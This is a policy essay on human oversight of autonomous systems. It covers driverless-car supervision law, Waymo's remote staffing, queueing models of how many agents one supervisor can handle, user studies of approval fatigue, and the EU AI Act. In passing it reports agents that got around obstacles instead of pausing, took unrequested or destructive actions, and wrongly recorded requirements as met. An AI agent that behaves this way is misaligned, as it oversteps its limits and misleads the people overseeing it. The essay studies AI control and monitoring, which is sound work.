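Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909, last amended May 2026), has allowed driverless cars in approved areas since 2021. Under section 1d, the remote worker, called the "technical supervision", must be a natural person, so neither a company nor a program can fill the role. The person must be able to switch off the self-driving function and approve manoeuvres.

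Section 1e requires the car to be able to drive in its approved area without anyone constantly monitoring it. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must enter a "risk-minimal state", which means stopping in the safest place possible with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The car must also stop if it develops a fault that affects its driving, reaches the edge of its approved area or loses its radio link. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must not carry it out.

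Most of the supervisor's duties in section 1f begin with a signal from the car. The supervisor must assess any manoeuvre the car proposes and approve it if it is safe, switch off the self-driving function as soon as the car indicates that this is necessary, and contact the passengers immediately when the car enters the risk-minimal state. A supervisor who reads a book between signals but responds promptly to each one has probably fulfilled these duties.

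Section 1g requires the car's keeper, usually the company running it, to store the times at which the supervisor approved manoeuvres, the commands sent to the car and the delay on the connection. An investigator could compare these records with the car's own data to see how long the car waited for the supervisor's answer.

A separate ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets the supervisor's qualifications. The supervisor needs a driving licence, training from the car's manufacturer, and a degree or technician's certificate in a relevant branch of engineering. The supervisor can delegate work to people with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. These assistants must train every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions.

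The ordinance also requires the supervisor to investigate why a car entered the risk-minimal state, and whether it needed to, before letting the car leave that state. Nothing similar stopped Enbridge's staff from twice restarting the Marshall pipeline without knowing what was wrong with it.

If the keeper no longer has qualified staff, or can't guarantee that someone can switch off the cars, the authority must withdraw its approval for the cars to drive in that area. The supervisor can also be personally liable. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service, a victim can claim from the keeper without proving fault, but a claim against the supervisor requires proof that they culpably breached a duty. Unlike a conventional driver, the supervisor is not presumed to have been at fault.

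A company testing a driverless car must still show that a technical supervisor will be on site and monitor the car at all times. German law therefore relaxes the duty to watch as the evidence about the car improves, much as the NRC's Part 53 does for reactors.

Keepers must fully inspect each car every 90 days. The digital industry association Bitkom calls this disproportionate in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) because the cars continuously diagnose themselves. But a car may have faults that its self-diagnosis can't detect, so some outside inspection seems worth keeping.

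### British operators and Californian assistants

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* places the duty on a company. A vehicle has "no user in charge" when nobody inside is responsible for taking over. According to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, such a vehicle needs an "authorised self-driving entity" that answers for how it drives and a licensed operator that oversees its journeys. These roughly correspond to the developer and deployer of an AI agent.

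Section 53 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it an offence to use a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight. The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations and licence conditions, which will largely determine how closely anyone has to watch. The licensing provisions were not in force when the Act became law, and in 2025 the government planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

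California's newest rules took effect more quickly. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced them on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They distinguish between remote drivers, who drive the car from elsewhere, and remote assistants, who help it in other ways. The DMV first proposed requiring a dedicated permit for both, but according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the final rules require one only for remote drivers. Assistants need an ordinary driver's licence, and both groups must meet training standards.

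The distinction makes sense because a delayed response can cause harm sooner in remote driving than in remote assistance. If a remote driver looks away for three seconds at 30 mph, the car travels about 130 feet unwatched, whereas an assistant who takes three seconds longer to answer a stopped car usually causes only a short delay.

ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that police can now cite the company when a car with no human driver commits a moving violation. Serious or repeated violations can lead the DMV to limit a company's fleet or routes, or to suspend or revoke its permit, according to Particle News' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks* (2026). Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must also meet separate California Public Utilities Commission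 requirements, which the new rules don't change.

| | Germany | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone watch continuously? | Only in trials | Depends on regulations and licence conditions | A remote driver must while driving; an assistant's role doesn't depend on it |
| Who needs permission? | The manufacturer for the car and the keeper for the area; the authority checks the supervisor's qualifications | The self-driving entity and the operator | The manufacturer and each remote driver; assistants need a driver's licence |
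| What happens after a breach? | The authority can withdraw approval; the supervisor may owe damages | Using a vehicle without licensed oversight is an offence | Notices to the company, limits on its fleet, or loss of its permit |

### Waymo's 70 assistants

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, disclosed its staffing after Senator Ed Markey questioned it and six other firms. His 14 questions covered how often remote staff intervened, where they worked, their qualifications and the delay on their connections, according to a report by the Office of Senator Markey (2026).

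In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company put the number of remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at about 70 at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles:

3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 people ≈ 43 vehicles per person

This is only a rough estimate of how many cars each person supervises. Some of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any moment, and the 70 people include the Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents.

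Waymo has too few remote staff to watch every ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, while Waymo's cars provide more than 400,000 rides. Even without breaks or idle time, the staff could give each ride less than two minutes of attention on average. Waymo has confirmed that its staff do not passively monitor live feeds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. They respond when a car sends a request, and the car itself resolves most requests before a person answers.

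Waymo describes its staff as advisers whose suggestions the car can reject. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only the US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle. All seven companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the Office of Senator Markey questions this claim, citing an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car. German law requires cars to be able to reject dangerous advice, so a regulator there could test for this before a car goes on the road.

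Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the companies disclosed how often their staff intervene. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether one person for every 43 cars is enough. One person might easily handle 43 cars if each needed help once a day, but be overwhelmed if each needed it every ten minutes. Markey plans to introduce a bill that would set reporting requirements and standards for remote workers' location, qualifications and connection delays. The most useful figures for a regulator would be the number of requests per car, how long each takes to handle and how long cars wait for an answer.

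### How many cars can one person supervise?

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists who studied how people control robots, proposed a simple measure called fan-out. It estimates the most robots that one person can handle:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work well without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then spends helping it. The "plus one" is the robot the person is helping at that moment.

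If each car calls twice an hour and each call takes 45 seconds, the car drives for 1,755 seconds between calls, so fan-out is 1,755 ÷ 45 + 1 = 40 cars. One person can handle that many only if the calls arrive one after another, with no overlaps or gaps. In practice, two cars may call at once, so one has to wait, and at other times the person may have nothing to do.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, deals with this. The first step is to work out what share of the time the person is busy. For 28 cars:

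28 cars × 2 calls × 45 seconds = 2,520 seconds of work an hour, or 70% of the time

If calls arrive at random and their lengths vary exponentially (most are short, but a few are much longer), the average wait before the person answers is:

busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) × average call length = 0.7 ÷ 0.3 × 45 = 105 seconds

The same formula gives very different waits as the fleet grows.

| Cars per person | Share of time busy | Average wait for an answer |
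|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40% | 30 seconds |
| 28 | 70% | 105 seconds |
| 36 | 90% | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| 40 | 100% | No stable average; the queue grows without limit |

Going from 28 cars to 36 adds less than a third to the workload but almost quadruples the wait. At 40 cars, the person has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell. The queue can't exceed 40 cars, because a car that is already waiting doesn't call again, but a fleet that spends much of its time waiting is of little use. An employer that sets staffing from the fan-out figure alone would therefore choose the number of cars at which the system breaks down.

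Sharing calls among a large team makes waits much rarer. If 70 people answer calls from 1,960 cars, each is still busy 70% of the time, but a call waits only when all 70 are busy, which under the same assumptions happens to about 0.3% of calls. A large company can therefore safely assign more cars to each person than a small one can, and a law that set a single maximum ratio of cars to staff would be too strict for some companies or too loose for others. A limit on waiting times would adapt better to companies of different sizes.

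Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per person would be slightly too high, even for a large team, if every car were on the road and made two 45-second calls an hour. Its cars may need less help than that, or fewer of them may be driving at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

The calculation for a large team assumes that cars call for help independently of one another. That assumption failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions, some in the middle of traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

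Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

An example with invented demand figures shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 700 cars ask for help at the same moment and 70 people are available, so each person has ten calls to answer. If each call takes 45 seconds, the average wait is about 3 minutes 20 seconds, and the last 70 cars wait almost seven minutes. If the cars then keep reaching traffic lights that are out and each asks for help ten times an hour, answering them would take about 88 people working full time. With only 70, the backlog would grow until the power returned or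 the company took cars off the road.

On an ordinary day, if the same 700 cars each called twice an hour, they would need the full attention of fewer than 18 people. Average demand is therefore a poor guide to how many staff a company needs in an emergency. Enbridge and Citigroup had a similar problem, because one fault at each company set off many alarms.

Waymo responded mainly by trying to reduce the number of requests. It said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is probably better than employing enough people for the worst day of the year, but it means the cars make more decisions alone in unusual conditions.

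California's new rules also require companies to answer a hotline for emergency workers within 30 seconds, according to Particle News, and officials can send electronic orders for cars to leave an area. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* gives 1 July 2026 as the date for the emergency provisions. The 30-second limit covers how quickly a person must answer, whereas the European trading rules set a precise deadline only for the software's alert. Staff who are already dealing with a backlog of cars can't easily answer that fast, so a company probably needs to keep some people free for the hotline.

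### When waiting is safe

A stopped car can still do harm, for example by blocking an ambulance or stranding a passenger on a dangerous road. German rules therefore require the company to remove a car immediately if its risk-minimal state endangers traffic. But in most places, a stationary car with its hazard lights on is much less dangerous than a moving one that can't handle the situation. A 105-second delay is annoying, but it usually doesn't make the original problem worse.

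An AI agent can have a safe state too. For example, the accounting agent can prepare a payment and wait for the clerk's approval. One clerk could supervise many such agents, and the queueing formula would give a reasonable estimate of how many.

The numbers look very different for an agent that doesn't wait. Suppose it acts every 3 seconds and a person needs 20 seconds to review each action:

20 seconds of review ÷ 3 seconds between actions ≈ 6.7 people

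Supervising one agent would take nearly seven people working without a pause, or about ten if each were busy only 70% of the time, like the person with 28 cars. They would keep up with the volume, but each reviewer would finish 20 seconds after the action began, too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

If the agent pauses for each review, one person is enough to supervise it. The agent works unattended for 3 seconds (neglect time) and each review takes 20 (interaction time), so one person can supervise 3 ÷ 20 + 1 = 1.15 agents (fan-out). But each action now takes 23 seconds instead of 3, which cuts the agent's speed to about an eighth. Few companies would pay for both an agent and a full-time reviewer at that speed. The arrangement becomes practical only if the agent pauses just for the few actions that matter, and even then each needless request takes some of the reviewer's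 time.

Some tasks have no safe state, such as defending a network during an attack, or moving customer records once the agent has deleted the old copies. Programs that an agent started on other machines may also keep running after it is stopped. In such cases, the deployer has to decide before the task begins what the agent should do if nobody answers. For example, the network agent might disconnect the affected computers, and the records agent could keep the old copies until someone has checked the new ones.

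The agent also has to recognise when to ask for help. In Germany, a driverless car that can't continue without breaking a traffic rule must stop and contact its supervisor. The PocketOS and Medicare agents could also have paused safely when they met an obstacle, but both looked for a way around it. A deployer can't rely on such agents to ask for help, so software outside the agent has to detect the obstacle, pause the agent and call a person.

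## What people do when they supervise coding and computer-use agents

Software can pause an agent and call a person, but that person still has to recognise the problem. In one experiment with more than 1,000 people, about 86% approved a clearly dangerous command that appeared among their ordinary permission requests.

Most of the direct evidence concerns coding agents and computer-use agents, which operate a web browser much as a person would. This evidence covers prior approval and after-the-fact review better than real-time monitoring, partly because people seldom watch agents work.

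### Developers who rarely watch

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them used coding agents every day. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered what the developer did before, during and after an agent's run.

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who checked its logs skimmed them. The developers put more effort into writing instructions and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and they talked most about reviewing the finished code.

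The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small. The developers broke large jobs into pieces that an agent could finish quickly, so it was easy to check the result instead of watching. Another reason, the interviews suggest, is that stepping in often didn't work. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

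When developers did notice trouble during a run, they usually relied on indirect signs, such as the agent taking unusually long. Such signs may reveal that an agent is stuck or confused, but a quick, destructive command doesn't produce them.

The developers took shortcuts when they reviewed finished code. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof the code was correct, and skimmed summaries. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know well. One developer released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked.

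Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for Microsoft, as the researchers do. The interviews are good evidence of what some heavy users do, but not of how common each habit is. People who give agents longer tasks may also watch them more.

### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic's usage data cover far more people, but the company collected and analysed the data itself, and they concern its own product. In its February 2026 study, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users.

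Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. This can be sensible, because someone who reads only the important parts of an agent's work may supervise it better than someone who approves a hundred actions without reading any of them.

The interruption rate doesn't show whether people step in at the right moments, though. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some people interrupted because they already had enough help. A few of the corrections may have prevented harm, but most interruptions seem to have been aimed at getting better or faster work.

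The figures also come from different groups of people. Users who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group even if nobody changed their habits.

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they were careless, because if 99% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they think harder about a whole plan than about a single command. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design.

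Many users turn the prompts off, which is the clearer sign of approval fatigue. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Users who get hundreds of such prompts in a session, and can't judge many of them, may understandably stop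 reading them.

### The dangerous-command experiment

Anthropic also tested whether people catch harmful commands before they run. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, a request to approve a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt. Approving the command had no real effect.

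The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode, in which an AI classifier labels each tool call as safe or risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The table combines Anthropic's figures for both.

| | Person rejected the command | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

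Requiring both the classifier and the person to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The people caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed. If a law required human approval on top of an automatic check, the approval could therefore add almost no protection.

Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% even when fresh. Breaks and shorter sessions probably wouldn't raise the catch rate much above 17%. The testers may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared much about a test environment that wasn't theirs. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

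Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default on most of its non-enterprise plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who approve manually may be doing riskier work.

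Despite its findings, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. This could be good advice if people concentrate better on a few decisions they know to be important, but the experiment didn't test whether they do.

### Approving what nobody asked for

People without technical training also supervise agents, such as those that handle their email or shopping. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

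One group approved or rejected every action. In a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The group with rules set in advance let through the most unrequested actions, even though people can write such rules calmly and the software then enforces them. By Yan's figures, that group let through about 60%, compared with about 46% under automated review and 40% when people decided on each action.

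The main reason was that people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group.

The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the users approved a larger share of unrequested actions. So approval fatigue can't be only a matter of volume, and a law that just cut the number of prompts might not make users answer more carefully. But Yan's three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which feature caused the result.

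Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because a user can be happy for an agent to do something useful that they forgot to request. The study is therefore less informative about clearly harmful actions, and Anthropic's test is better evidence on those.

The people who decided on every action in Yan's study stopped about 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were unrequested, which gave people many reasons to be suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Real supervision is usually more like Anthropic's experiment because most of what an agent does is harmless.

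### Finding errors in finished work

An obvious remedy is to give supervisors a better display. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that shows its plan, a text record of its actions and screenshots of the websites it visits.

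In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Across the three tasks, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and used an estimate. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

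The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Two people noticed, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. Live monitoring caught this error only by luck, since nobody could follow three tasks closely at once.

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. People recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They took longest with the specification, almost nine minutes per answer compared with about six and a half for the others. Each summary was used with different tasks, so some of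 the gap may be due to task difficulty.

People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. The flowchart probably encouraged this, because it showed the steps clearly but hid the details where the agent had gone wrong. The developers who relied on an agent's plan to understand what it had done took a similar risk.

The third study more carefully compared the original display with a new interface, which the researchers built around the specification, with links from each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new people each judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

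| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught exactly as many wrong answers with the new interface as with the old one. They caught them about 41 seconds faster, but there were so few participants that this difference could be due to chance. The clearest change was in confidence, which rose most when people had missed an error, but even that result was barely distinguishable from no effect.

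The researchers suspect that the interface's green check marks made people too confident. The marks came from the agent's own record, so the interface showed one even if the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement. Citigroup's trader made a similar mistake after looking at a field that showed the expected number for the wrong reason. As in Lemkin's case, supervisors need a source of information that the agent doesn't control.

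The people in this study reviewed finished work and took almost four minutes per answer. At that speed, one person could check about 15 answers an hour without a break and would still miss nearly half of the wrong ones.

### Does supervision wear down the supervisor?

Fatigue within a session usually passes after a rest, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent also does slower damage, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". As the agent takes over a task, its supervisor gets less practice at it and pays less attention to how it is going. When the agent eventually fails in an unusual way, the supervisor no longer has the skill or the context to step in.

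They also describe a possible feedback loop, because developers can use people's approvals to train their models. If tired supervisors approve plans that are short, confidently worded and easy to skim, training may lead the agent to produce more of them, which makes careful review even less likely.

The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Its most direct evidence about supervising agents includes interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Samir Passi co-wrote both the paper and the interview study. One developer interviewed found it surprisingly hard to change a font size in code an agent had written. This shows that people don't know code they didn't write, which is a problem for a supervisor, but not that the developer had become worse at programming.

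Much of the other evidence comes from older research on automation and from studies of people using AI for other work. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That result is only weak evidence that a clerk who supervises payment agents will become worse at spotting forged invoices.

The inference is still plausible because people generally get worse at things they stop doing, and US nuclear regulators already require reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts to keep their licences active. But none of this evidence comes from studies that tracked people supervising agents over months and measured whether they caught fewer errors. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about how AI was changing their work and found "both hope and concern", but a survey of opinions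 can't measure skill.

An employer could test this directly and fairly simply by giving its supervisors a set of planted errors when they start and a similar set six months later. It could then compare the change in how many they catch with the change among colleagues who still do the work by hand.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while keeping track of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to rule it out. The experienced users in Anthropic's data had clearly adapted in some way, though nobody has shown whether they became better or worse at preventing harm.

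### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies for developers and deployers and recommend using several together, but they do not test them in combination. The table applies some of their proposals to the accounts clerk from the earlier examples and compares them with what the other studies found.

| Proposal | What the clerk would do | Evidence from people supervising agents |
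|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the agent's | Look up the supplier's account number before seeing the proposed payment | None in these studies |
| Reserve approval for important actions | Approve only payments to new or changed accounts | Mixed: users reject plans more often than single commands, but Yan's rules cut prompts and weakened protection |
| Take breaks and rotate tasks | Stop reviewing after an hour and do other work | People catch less in long sessions, but nobody tested whether breaks restore their performance |
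| Plant known errors | Receive an occasional forged invoice | Anthropic used this method to measure people's attention, not to improve it |
| Separate the supervisor from whoever benefits | Have no target for the number of payments approved | None in these studies |

Planted errors would be especially useful for enforcement because they produce evidence that an ordinary log can't. Suppose an employer plants ten forged invoices over a few months, and a clerk has to catch at least eight. If each catch is independent, a clerk who catches 90% of forgeries has a 93% chance of passing, while one who catches half has about a 5% chance. About one in fourteen of the good clerks would fail by bad luck, so a failed test should lead to a second one before anybody faces a penalty.

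Regular tests may also help people stay alert, because they make errors less rare. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring supervisors this closely is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results for other purposes, such as performance reviews. People may also learn to pass the test without supervising any better, for example by looking for spelling mistakes if every planted invoice has one.

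### What a penalty might change

None of the reports on these experiments describes a penalty for missing a harmful action. Anthropic's testers could approve the dangerous command without consequences, and Yan's participants supervised a simulation. The 80 people who judged agents' requests in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) were unpaid volunteers. There seems to be no published experiment on how well people catch an agent's harmful actions when they would lose money, a job or a licence for missing one.

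This is a serious gap, because an enforceable duty would add a penalty. People who click "yes" because nothing depends on it would probably read more carefully if they could lose a week's pay. The 13.6% catch rate may therefore understate how well supervisors would do under such a duty.

A penalty would do much less for people who can't tell that an action is dangerous. Suppose a clerk is allowed to let an agent export a customer list and email a supplier. Either action is fine alone, but together they could send private data outside the company. If the approval screen shows only the email, even a clerk who fears the penalty could miss the problem.

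Penalties can also make people too cautious. A supervisor who is penalized for every harmful action they approve, but not for blocking safe ones, has good reason to reject anything unfamiliar. The employer would then lose much of the agent's benefit and might look for ways around the supervisor.

Earlier cases are only a rough guide. Operators slept at Peach Bottom even though they could lose their licences, and Vasquez watched a show even though Arizona law banned it. Individual penalties don't guarantee attention, but we don't know how many other operators and drivers stayed alert because of the threat of punishment.

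An experiment like Anthropic's could help answer the question. Testers could start with a bonus and lose a large part of it for each dangerous command they approved and a small part for each safe one they rejected. Half of them could also see a plain description of what each command would do. If the bonus alone led testers to catch many more dangerous commands, that would support penalties for careless supervisors. If only the descriptions helped, placing the duty on the developers who design the prompts would do more good.

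## The EU AI Act and human oversight of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act places its oversight duties on companies, not on the individuals who do the overseeing. The provider (roughly, the developer) must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must choose capable people to oversee it. These duties cover only "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. The duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

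### What providers and deployers must do

Article 14 concerns design. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. "As appropriate and proportionate", they must enable supervisors to:

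- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor its operation for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or use a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state.

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions when using the system and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. If a risk appears, the deployer must suspend use, as Steptoe's *Obligations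 for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) notes.

An employer that assigned one clerk to oversee forty high-risk agents, with no time to check them, would arguably breach the "support" requirement in Article 26, even if the clerk were fully trained. But the article doesn't limit how many systems one person may oversee, so an authority would have to argue each case separately.

### No general duty to watch live

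Neither article requires a person to watch each action as it happens. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, and deployers must monitor it, but there is no general rule on how closely or quickly they must do so. Depending on the system, a deployer might watch it live, approve some of its actions or review a sample every week. The EU's trading rules are much stricter, requiring real-time monitoring and an alert within five seconds. A California bill, SB 833, proposes an explicit real-time rule for AI.

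A duty to watch or approve can still arise through the provider's instructions, because deployers have to follow them. If the instructions for a recruitment agent require a person to approve each rejection before the agent sends it, an employer that switches the approvals off breaches Article 26. But providers have a commercial reason to require little oversight, since customers buy agents to save labour. The main check on this is the rule that oversight must suit the risk, which is too vague to settle whether reviewing a weekly sample is enough.

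The Act leaves room for automatic limits. Under Recital 73, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that a system has built-in constraints it cannot override (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*). These constraints resemble the hard blocks in trading software. But recitals only help courts interpret a law, so this one does not by itself oblige a provider to build such limits.

The two articles also provide no fine for an employee who oversees a system badly. An employed recruiter who approves a hundred rejections without reading any of them has breached neither article, although the employer may have. This makes the supervisor less likely to become a moral crumple zone, at least under the Act's own penalties. A self-employed recruiter who uses the system for their own business is a deployer, however, so Article 26 does apply to them.

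### Two people for biometric identification

The Act sets a more specific prior approval rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The second person helps more if the two make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If the same blurry image misleads both of them, the figure could be close to 30%. The requirement to verify matches separately stops the second person from just endorsing the first one's view, but a blurry image can still mislead them both.

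The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so this exception may remove the check for some of the people who need it most.

### Fines, dates and unfinished guidance

Under Article 99, a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its global annual turnover, according to a handbook by Standard Intelligence. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that providers also face a substantial fine for breaching Article 14. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, 3% is €60 million. A 1% chance of that fine has an expected cost of €600,000, enough to pay several supervisors. However, these are maximum fines, and an authority could impose much less.

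The oversight duties do not apply yet, so no authority can fine anyone for breaching them. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, but weeks beforehand the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

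A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the law. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard covering human oversight, prEN 18229-1, had not entered public enquiry by early 2026. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also late. It consulted on a draft until 23 June 2026, and the guidelines were still in draft in September, when *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) described them. Under the draft, adding a person to the process does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person can't actually overturn its output. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers companies a guideline on Article 14 itself.

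The EU and its member states will share enforcement. If the same company makes both an agent and the general-purpose model behind it, the Commission's AI Office will generally supervise that company. National authorities will supervise most of the employers that use the agent. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. That may be soon enough to correct a badly designed product, but it is too slow to replace a supervisor who can stop the agent.

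### A recruitment agent and a server agent

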